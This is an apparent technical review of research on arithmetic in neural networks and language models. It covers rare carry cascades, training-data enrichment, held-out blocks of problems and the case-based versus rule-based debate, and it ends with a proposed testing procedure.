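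The proof applies to weights that Ito and colleagues set by hand, 280 of them for logical expressions. But networks trained from random weights on expressions of depth one and two also solved deeper ones without error. The same design reached 100% accuracy on nested modular arithmetic. As with coupled positions, part of the method is built in, since the position encoding tracks depth and every expression must be fully bracketed.

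Length in this work means the length of an expression, not of a number. Modular arithmetic suits the design because every intermediate result belongs to a fixed, finite set, so the network only needs to learn a table for one operation and apply it repeatedly. Ordinary integers are unbounded, and a network that adds them digit by digit must also carry digits between columns.

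## Rare carries within the trained range

Networks can also fail on numbers no longer than those in training. Some hard cases appear so rarely in random samples that a network can score well on random problems without having learned to solve those cases. For addition, the best-studied hard case is the carry cascade, in which a carry passes through several digit positions in a row.

### How often carries cascade

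In 555 + 446, the units digits add up to 11, so the answer ends in 1 and a carry goes to the tens. The tens digits add up to only 9, but the carry makes it 10, which gives a 0 and another carry. The same happens in the hundreds column, and the answer is 1001.

With uniform digits, a column starts a carry with probability 0.45. Ten of the 100 digit pairs add up to exactly 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one. The probability that a carry starts in a given column and passes through at least $k$ more is therefore

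$$0.45 \times 10^{-k}.$$

The cascade in 555 + 446 has a probability of 0.45%. In a five-digit sum, a carry that passes through at least two more columns can start in any of three places, and no sum can contain two such carries, so 1.35% of uniform sums have one. About one in 22,000 five-digit sums has a carry that starts in the units column and passes through all four others. For ten-digit numbers, about one sum in 2.2 billion has a carry across the full width.

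Sampling operands log-uniformly gives more small operands, but it does not make long carry cascades more common than uniform sampling does. If one digit in a column is uniform and independent of the other, the two add up to 9 with probability 0.1, however the other digit is distributed.

### Neural GPUs

*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) studied an early design for learning arithmetic. A Neural GPU applies the same local operations once for each symbol in the input, so longer problems get more computation. After training on 20-digit numbers, successful networks solved more than 99% of random 100-digit sums but failed on many sums with long carries.

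In binary, the networks typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 places. In decimal, most became unreliable beyond six places. Longer carries are rarer, since each additional place halves their frequency in binary and divides it by ten in decimal, so both limits correspond to a frequency of roughly one in a million. The training numbers were also 20 digits long, so their length could explain the binary limit equally well. But length does not explain the decimal limit, because a seven-place carry fits easily into a 20-digit number.

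A few networks did much better by chance. Price and colleagues trained the decimal network with 1,121 random seeds and measured how long a carry had to be before the error rate passed 50%. For 94% of the networks, this length was between 7 and 9 digits. Nearly all the others reached at least 33, and the best reached 112. Adding long carries to the training data didn't remove the limit, as the network usually got carries of length 20 right but not those of length 30, which cannot occur in 20-digit training numbers.

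Multiplication had similar gaps. One network multiplied 2 by 2 correctly but failed when 99 zeros preceded each 2, a pattern that random 100-digit numbers practically never contain. Networks with different seeds failed on different zero-padded problems, so averaging several networks removes those errors, but all of the networks had trouble with long carries.

### A rule that covers two columns

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, analysed a transformer with one layer and three attention heads, the parts that gather information from other tokens. It adds five-digit numbers and writes the answer in the usual order. By disabling individual parts, they worked out that it combines three facts for each of the middle digits:

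- the last digit of the column's own sum
- whether the next column to the right starts a carry, adds up to 9, or does neither
- whether the column after that starts a carry

This is enough for 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column, but not for 445 + 555, where it passes through two.

The rule fails when two neighbouring columns each add up to 9 and a carry arrives from the right, which happens in 1.35% of uniform five-digit sums. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained such a network again in a follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (revised 2026). The network got 12,621 of a million questions wrong, or 1.26%, which they describe as 99% accuracy. They do not say how they drew the test questions, but the error rate is close enough to 1.35% to suggest mostly uniform sampling.

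The follow-up gives 0901 as the one-layer network's answer to 555 + 446. A rule that checks only one column to the right for a carry produces that answer, but it would get about 17% of uniformly sampled sums wrong. A rule that checks two columns produces 0001 and fits the measured error rate much better.

Rarity cannot fully explain these errors, because Quirke and Barez had already made cascades more common in the training data. They assume that such a small network lacks the capacity for the full method and learns the common cases first. They suggest targeted training data and a different architecture as possible remedies, and the follow-up used both.

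### Altering 60% of the training data

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small transformers on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Nearly all had two or three layers. They looked for problems that early networks got wrong, then altered 60% of the training examples to include more such problems and left the rest random.

For addition, they changed randomly chosen digits in one operand so that those columns added up to 9. If this affected half the columns, a carry across all five columns of a five-digit sum would occur about once in 50 altered examples instead of once in 22,000. For subtraction, they added 1 to every digit of the second operand that was 8 or less, which produces more negative answers. They also included more subtraction problems with identical operands, because an early network output −000000 for these instead of +000000. This raised their share of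 six-digit problems from 0.0001% to 0.6%.

The paper gives a frequency of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the "deepest-cascade class" in ten-digit questions but doesn't define the class. The figure fits carries that start in one column and pass through at least four more. These can start in any of six columns, so their frequency is 6 × 0.45 × 10⁻⁴, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. A carry across all ten columns is several hundred thousand times rarer.

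Quirke and colleagues tested each network on one million questions and called it accurate if it made fewer than 10 errors. Of the 46 networks, 29 met this standard:

| Task | Networks | Accurate | Most errors per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 | 13 | 12,621 |
| Subtraction | 7 | 2 | 6,672 |
| Both | 23 | 14 | 11,066 in addition, 4,164 in subtraction |

For networks trained on both tasks, the standard applies to each operation separately, and two of the 14 made more than 10 errors in total. The three addition networks that missed the standard were the one-layer network, a 14-digit network with 199 errors and a 15-digit network with exactly 10. The accurate networks also solved sums with long cascades of carries, such as 555,555,555 + 444,444,448.

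Subtraction alone was much less reliable, although long borrows are no rarer than long carries. A borrow starts in 45 of 100 digit pairs and passes through the ten pairs with equal digits. Two six-digit subtraction networks with the same design and training length but different seeds made 2 and 3,889 errors per million. The training data may be partly responsible. The paper's introduction mentions enriching the data with borrow cascades, but the detailed list of changes includes nothing that specifically makes long borrows common.

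Quirke and colleagues disabled and swapped parts of the accurate networks to find out how they handle cascades. The method they found classifies each column by its sum. A column that adds up to 10 or more certainly carries, one that adds up to 8 or less certainly doesn't, and one that adds up to 9 is undecided. An undecided column takes the result of the next column to the right. In 555 + 446, the hundreds and tens are undecided and the units carry, so all three columns carry. The network can therefore write the leading 1 before any other digit. All 27 accurate networks that could add contained the parts needed for this method.

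### Whether data or depth made the difference

The one-layer network was trained on extra cascades and still failed on them, while most of the deeper networks were trained on extra cascades and succeeded. Quirke and colleagues do not report results for a two-layer network trained on unaltered random sums, so their study does not show how much the extra cascades contributed to that success.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether enriching the training data lowered the loss. According to its appendix on training data, adding edge cases did lower it. Its appendix on training details lists more frequent cascades among the changes that sped up training but did not lower the loss. The smallest design that reduced the loss substantially had two layers and three heads. Both accounts could be true if enrichment helped only once the network was deep enough. A second layer can use results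 computed by the first, which would help with combining the three-way classifications from several columns.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of data. It tested networks on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry, a longer version of 381 + 619 = 1000. Networks that wrote the answer in the usual order could solve random sums longer than those in training, but not the sums with the longest carry. When the training sums were balanced by carries, networks could solve those in the usual order too. Because the test numbers were longer than the training numbers, the original failure was not quite a failure within the trained range. Lee and colleagues raised accuracy on three-digit sums with three carries from 95.0% to 98.2% by balancing carries.

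Reversing the digits of the answer reduces the need for such balancing. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, networks that wrote the units digit first could solve long sums with long carries without balancing. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested their self-trained networks on at least 500 sums for each length of carry cascade. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect with reversed digits, but fell to 80% in the usual order when a carry crossed all 20 digits. Carries were not a major obstacle in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, who also reversed the digits.

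### Unusual sums after uniform training

Zhao and colleagues tested six-layer networks that had trained only on uniform operands from 0 to 999 and wrote the answer's digits in reverse order. Separate networks handled sums of two, three and four operands, and each was more than 97% accurate on ordinary test sums. The table shows their accuracy on three special test sets. The brackets give the share of uniform training problems that meet each set's conditions, as implied by its definition.

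| Test sums | Two operands | Three operands | Four operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry in every column | 99.99% (13%) | 99.48% (0.6%) | 95.17% (0.01%) |
| Same hundreds and tens digits in all operands | 99.98% (0.9%) | 99.15% (0.009%) | 97.07% (0.00009%) |
| Total within 2 of a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03% (0.5%) | 97.22% (0.5%) | 95.25% (0.5%) |

The hard-carry test is fairly easy for two operands because it only requires each column to carry, as in 999 + 999, and most of these columns would carry without receiving a carry. Problems with totals near 1,000 test cascades better. In about half of them, a carry from the units column passes through both the tens and the hundreds, as in 555 + 446. The two-operand network did worst on this group, with about 2% of answers wrong.

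Rarity only partly explains these results. Sums near a multiple of 1,000 are equally common for any number of operands, yet accuracy on them falls as operands are added. With four operands, the network did better on shared digits than on large carries, although shared digits are about a hundred times rarer in training. Shared digits do not make the columns harder to add, whereas each carry of 3 requires an unusually large column total. Zhao and colleagues also sampled answers from the network's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely digit, which may have caused some of the errors.

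### Failures that nobody has looked for

Enrichment requires the designer to know which cases to add. Quirke and colleagues could add more subtractions with identical operands because they had noticed the model answering −000000, with the wrong sign. The formula for carry cascades does not predict that failure, and a million random six-digit subtractions would include only about one with identical operands.

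Zhao and colleagues found another hidden failure when they trained networks to sort four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9,999. The networks reached perfect accuracy on numbers drawn this way early in training. But accuracy stayed below 10% when the four numbers all had different lengths, from one to four digits. Only about two of the 100,000 training examples would have had this combination of lengths. When the numbers shared their first three digits, the networks ordered the last digits correctly only about 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then balanced the training set for number length and shared leading digits.

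Enriching the test set has the same limit. For some tasks, *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) draws training and test examples from the same enriched distribution, so a rare case the designer did not think of can be missing from both.

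## What a high test score shows

A network can fail on rare carries and still score well on random problems, because a random test contains hardly any. The network may also get problems right by working from similar ones in its training set instead of using a general method. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a correct output from a language model is not evidence that the model applied a rule.

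Random test sets are especially poor at showing whether a network has learned a general procedure for addition. Suppose a network is trained on a random 70% of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and tested on the rest. Away from the edges of the range, each test pair has eight neighbours whose operands differ from its own by at most 1. The chance that training includes none of them is $0.3^8$, or about one in 15,000. A network that had memorized 46 + 48 = 94 could add 1 to get 47 + 48. It could solve nearly every other test problem this way, so a perfect score would not show whether it used this method or column addition.

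### Leaving out a block of problems

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They left out a block of neighbouring pairs, the 441 in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. The training set still contained every number and more than 95% of the pairs. GPT-2 solved left-out pairs near the edge of the block but failed towards the middle, where the nearest training pair is up to 11 steps away. When it was trained on a random 70% of all pairs instead, it scored 100% on the rest.

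The same hole appeared in four other tasks: sums modulo 113, addition in base 9, the formula $a + 2b + 3$, and word problems about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits. Moving the block did not remove it. Nor did evening out how often each number occurred, or extending the range to 500 with a block to match. GPT-2-medium, with 355 million parameters, generally did better than GPT-2 on blocks of this size or larger, but it still had holes. Hu and colleagues also tried larger models and a small network trained only on modular sums:

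| Network | Task | Accuracy in the block | Accuracy after a random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | All five tasks | Low in the middle | 100% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned, block half as wide | Addition | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2, from scratch | Base 9, up to 99 | Low in the middle | Above 98% |
| Llama-2-7B, from scratch | Base 9, up to 99 | 30.2% | 92% |
| Llama-2-7B, from scratch | Base 9, up to 699 | Many errors | 100% |
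| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | Base 9 | No clear hole | – |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | Base 9, letters as digits | Low in the middle | – |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | Base 9, up to 699 | 97.5% | 99.98% |
| One-layer transformer, from scratch | Sums modulo 59 | Holes in all five runs | 100% |

In the last row, the block contained 289 of the 3,481 possible pairs, so the network trained on the other 92%. It still failed on part of the block, whereas training on a random 80% of pairs was enough for a perfect score. The choice of pairs must therefore affect the result.

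The fine-tuned language models fit the sceptical view less well. Llama-2-7B had no clear hole on ordinary base 9 digits. Its errors lay along lines of pairs with the same sum, both inside and outside the block, which suggests trouble with particular answers. Hu and colleagues reply that they may have removed the wrong cases, or that the model may have been trained on such sums before fine-tuning, and they note that its accuracy fell to 51% on six-digit sums. These cautions are fair, but the experiment cannot refute the hypothesis if a hole counts as evidence for reliance on cases and the absence of one only means that the wrong cases were removed. The GPT-3.5 result is even harder to explain by similar cases. The block removed from its training data was 301 numbers wide, so pairs in the middle were about 150 steps from any training pair, and the model still got 97.5% of the block right.

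### Missing neighbours or missing digit pairs

Leaving the block from 40 to 60 out of training removes neighbouring sums as well as every sum whose tens digits are 4 and 4, 4 and 5, or 5 and 5. A network that adds column by column would then have no example of these digit pairs in the tens place.

This matters most for the networks that Hu and colleagues trained to write out each column. Their errors formed triangles. They solved 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. No training problem contains that step, because the units column never receives a carry. Hu and colleagues conclude that the networks reproduce steps from their training data. But they define rule-based reasoning as relying on a finite set of basic steps that a reasonable training set can cover. Column addition with a table of digit sums meets that definition, so these networks look much like rule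 followers whose tables are missing a few entries.

Holding out a block half as wide, from 45 to 55, leaves every combination of tens digits and incoming carry in the training set, and GPT-2 scored 100% on that block without written steps. Missing digit combinations cannot explain every result, though. Without written steps, GPT-2 solved pairs near the edge of the larger block, even though the training set lacks the same digit combinations for those pairs as for pairs in the middle. This suggests that it relied on neighbouring training pairs. GPT-2 did worse on the smaller block with written steps than without them, which neither explanation predicts.

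### What traced networks do

The main argument against the sceptical view comes from studies of how trained networks compute their answers. Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a transformer trained on modular addition represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a similar network trained on a random 60% of pairs modulo 113. The network first partly memorised these pairs, then switched to a compact general method that also solved the remaining ones. The addition networks that Quirke and colleagues analysed also contain the parts needed to handle carries in general.

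*Arithmetic with Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2023) tests a small language model on binary addition and multiplication, where a small change to the input can change many digits of the answer, so blending the answers to similar problems works badly. The model still solved problems outside its training set, and Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that it computes with the values of the numbers. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that kernel methods, which compare a new problem with stored ones by a fixed measure of similarity, need a constant fraction of all pairs to learn modular addition. It attributes the late jump in networks' accuracy to training that moves beyond this kind of comparison. However, a network could still compare new problems with stored ones by a measure of similarity that it learned during training.

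Hu and colleagues ran their modulo 59 experiment in a setting where earlier work had found the method of angles, and holes still appeared. Every number in the block occurred in training with 42 of its 59 possible partners, so a network that learned an angle for each number and always added the angles would have answered correctly there. Apparently none of the five networks did this throughout.

However, the failure of the network trained without the block does not show that the network trained on random pairs depended on neighbouring cases. The network trained on random pairs may have learned a general method, since a method that fails in any region raises the training loss. Training never penalised the other network's errors inside the block.

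Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, prove that training data can decide between two methods in this way, though for copying and not arithmetic. A trigger symbol appears twice in a sequence, and the network has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. In training, equally many filler symbols, $\ell$, precede each appearance, so the network can either look for the trigger or memorise the position to copy from. Both methods fit every training example. Which one the network learns depends on

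$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

where $q_\ell$ is the probability of the filler length $\ell$. With a single length, $R$ is 1. With lengths from 10 to 19 equally common, it is about 0.14. Below a threshold that shrinks as the number of possible triggers grows, the network learns to look for the trigger and also solves sequences with unequal amounts of filler. Well above it, the network learns positions and fails on some of them. The proof covers a one-layer transformer and a simplified training procedure with one large step for each of two weight matrices.

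For sums modulo 59, numerical closeness cannot explain the holes by itself. A network trained from scratch starts with random vectors for its 59 number symbols, so at first 29 is no more similar to 30 than to 41. Multiplying all operands and answers by 5 modulo 59 renames the symbols and keeps every sum correct, but it scatters the block's numbers, 21 to 37, over the whole range. Leaving out all pairs of these scattered numbers would produce holes as often as leaving out the original block. If similar cases matter here, the network must have learned which numbers are similar.

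### An experiment that could separate the two readings

One could restore a few of the missing pairs to the training set, say 15 of the 289 from the modulo 59 block, all close together by the network's own measure of similarity. A control network would instead get 15 extra copies of pairs from outside the block. If networks rely on similar cases, accuracy should recover around the restored pairs and stay low elsewhere in the block. If leaving out the block had led the network to learn a different method, the restored pairs could be enough to rule that method out, and accuracy should rise across the whole block. That rise might occur only in some runs, so the experiment needs many seeds.

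Internal measurements would make the result easier to interpret. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) uses two for modular addition. The first is the share of variation in the network's hidden activity that depends only on $a + b$. The second is the accuracy on held-out pairs of a new output layer, fitted to the training pairs alone while the rest of the network stays fixed. In 20 runs modulo 31, the new layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output did. If a new output layer solved the left-out block when the network could not, the internal features would already support a general method, and the failure would come from how the network's own output layer uses them.

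### Which barrier a network has crossed

A rising score on held-out problems can also have several causes. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, separated some of them in very small transformers. Shintani trained the models on all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers, including those with leading zeros, and then tested them on sums of three-digit numbers.

A program can score 100% on a random split of the two-digit sums by collecting column rules from the training problems and applying them to the test problems. Each rule gives the answer digit and outgoing carry for two digits and an incoming carry. There are only 200 such rules, and a random 80% of the sums contains all of them. If the training set leaves out certain pairs of units digits, the same program scores 0% on the test, or 85% if it may swap the operands. Even a program that only follows rules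 can therefore fail when the training set has gaps. Failing such a test is evidence that a network lacks a general method only if the training set still contains every rule that the method needs.

Shintani's networks failed for a different reason at each stage. Those with ordinary absolute position encodings got 92% of two-digit sums right, but only 0.08% when the same numbers had an extra leading zero, as in 049 + 007. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44% but lowered it to 59% on the original layout. The networks still failed almost completely on true three-digit sums. They treated the hundreds digit of the answer as a sign that a carry had arrived, which is correct for every sum of two numbers below 100. Adding examples aimed at this mistake raised accuracy from almost 0% to between 2.5% and 4.5%, while repeating the same amount of old data had almost no effect.

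The networks next had to learn to combine the correct upper digits with the correct lower ones. Examples designed to teach this raised accuracy from 31–42% to 54–70%, depending on the carries involved. The remaining errors were mostly in the tens digit. In a somewhat larger network, a last set of examples raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%. These stages may occur only in such tiny networks, which did not fully master even two-digit addition. But they show that similar gains in a total score can come from fixing the layout, the meaning of a digit or the way digits combine.

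### Tests of large language models

The training set of a language model is rarely known, so researchers cannot leave out a block and retrain. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead tested for properties they expect of any system that follows the rules of addition. The 12 models they tested scored between 73.8% and 99.8% on sums of numbers up to $2^{64}$. Replacing the ten digits with unfamiliar symbols cut accuracy to 7.5% or less. Some models with seven or eight billion parameters solved $A + B$ but not $B + A$ for about a fifth of pairs. Accuracy also fell on numbers with four to six digits and recovered on those with eight to ten, although a consistent method should not do better on longer numbers.

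Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns. The failures with reversed operands are good evidence that at least the smaller models lack a fully general method. The symbol test is less clear, because a model also has to learn ten new digits from the prompt, and one with a sound method for ordinary digits might still fail. The letter experiment of Hu and colleagues avoids this problem because Llama-2-7B was trained on the new symbols. It got nearly all its training sums right, but there was still a gap in the sums it could do.

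Accuracy can also vary with length because of how a model groups digits. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier on 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, asking for only the answer. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It processes digits in groups of three, so any other length leaves a shorter group at the end. Many of its errors came from misaligning the two operands.

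The other common error was a wrong carry where a column added up to 9 or 10. For several models, these errors looked largely independent of one another. About a fifth of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 1% chance of error in each of these columns would give about 96% accuracy on 20-digit sums and 82% on 100-digit ones. A model can thus follow roughly the right procedure and still be unreliable, a possibility missed by classifying models as using either cases or rules.

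Studies of the models' internals also disagree. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) finds that information about different parts of a sum becomes readable at different layers of LLaMA-3-8B, while *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) concludes that Gemma-2-2b does not learn general rules. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models follow a partial rule, in which they check one column ahead for a carry and fail when that column adds up to 9. A model can apply this rule without having seen a similar problem in training, but it will get some sums wrong.

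Training can help a model follow explicit rules. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on just 100 sums of up to five digits. Each prompt included a program for column addition, and each answer quoted every step. The model then solved more than 95% of 12-digit sums. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, stating the rules in the prompt without such training lowered accuracy.

### How many random problems a test needs

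Suppose a class of problems has frequency $f$. A random test of $n$ problems contains none of them with probability

$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-fn}.$$

For a 95% chance of at least one, this must be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{f} \approx \frac{3}{f}.$$

For a carry that starts in the units column of a five-digit sum and passes through all the other columns, $f = 4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, so the test needs about 67,000 problems. A test of 1,000 problems has a 4% chance of including such a carry, and a test of 10,000 has a 36% chance. For a carry across all ten columns of a ten-digit sum, the test needs 6.7 billion problems.

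One test problem gives little information about a network's accuracy on a whole class of problems. If the network solves all of $m$ problems from a class, its error rate on that class is below about $3/m$ with 95% confidence, by the same calculation. Bounding the error rate at 1% therefore takes about 300 problems. A random sample would need 6.7 million five-digit sums to include 300 full-width carries on average, but a program can construct 300 directly.

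### A test procedure

The following steps deal with the failures described so far:

1. State the sampling rules for both training and testing. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) points out that a network can have a low loss on training sums with many zeros and a high loss on sums without any. With 16 terms modulo 257 and the better mixture of Saxena and colleagues, a network that failed on every sum without zeros could score 86% on problems drawn like its training set, but at most 6% on uniform ones.

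2. Report accuracy for each class of problem as well as overall. Charton's base 30 network got 94.7% of random pairs right with only 27 of 100 greatest common divisors correct.

3. Leave out whole regions in addition to random problems, as Hu and colleagues did. First check that training still covers every digit pair and carry in each column, because Shintani's rule-following program fails without them.

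4. Change the length and the range of the numbers separately. Shintani's networks failed on familiar numbers with one extra zero, so an ordinary three-digit test would have mixed up two problems. The test should also cover every length, since GPT-5's accuracy depended on whether the length was a multiple of three.

5. Construct rare cases, about 300 for each class. Columns that add up to 9 with a carry arriving from the right are an obvious choice for addition, given the partial rules that researchers have found in both small networks and language models.

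6. Require the whole answer to be exact, or give the score that guessing would achieve. If an answer modulo $q$ may be off by up to $t$ in either direction, a random guess is right with probability $(2t+1)/q$, which is about what the networks that Saxena and colleagues trained on 16 or more uniform terms scored. Partial credit can mislead too. Shintani's networks trained on both layouts predicted 85% of characters correctly in the longer layout, given the correct preceding ones, but got only 44% of answers entirely right.

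7. Repeat the training with several seeds and report all of them, because networks with the same design and data can differ widely on long numbers. In Shintani's last comparison, the new examples helped in 9 of 10 paired runs, which would happen by luck about 1% of the time. The length of training should be fixed in advance, since *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) warns that held-out accuracy partway through training does not predict the final result. Each score also needs a margin of error. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tests addition with up to 100 problems per length and reports 95% Wilson intervals, a standard range for a proportion. By the basic formula, even 100 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true accuracy of 96.3%.
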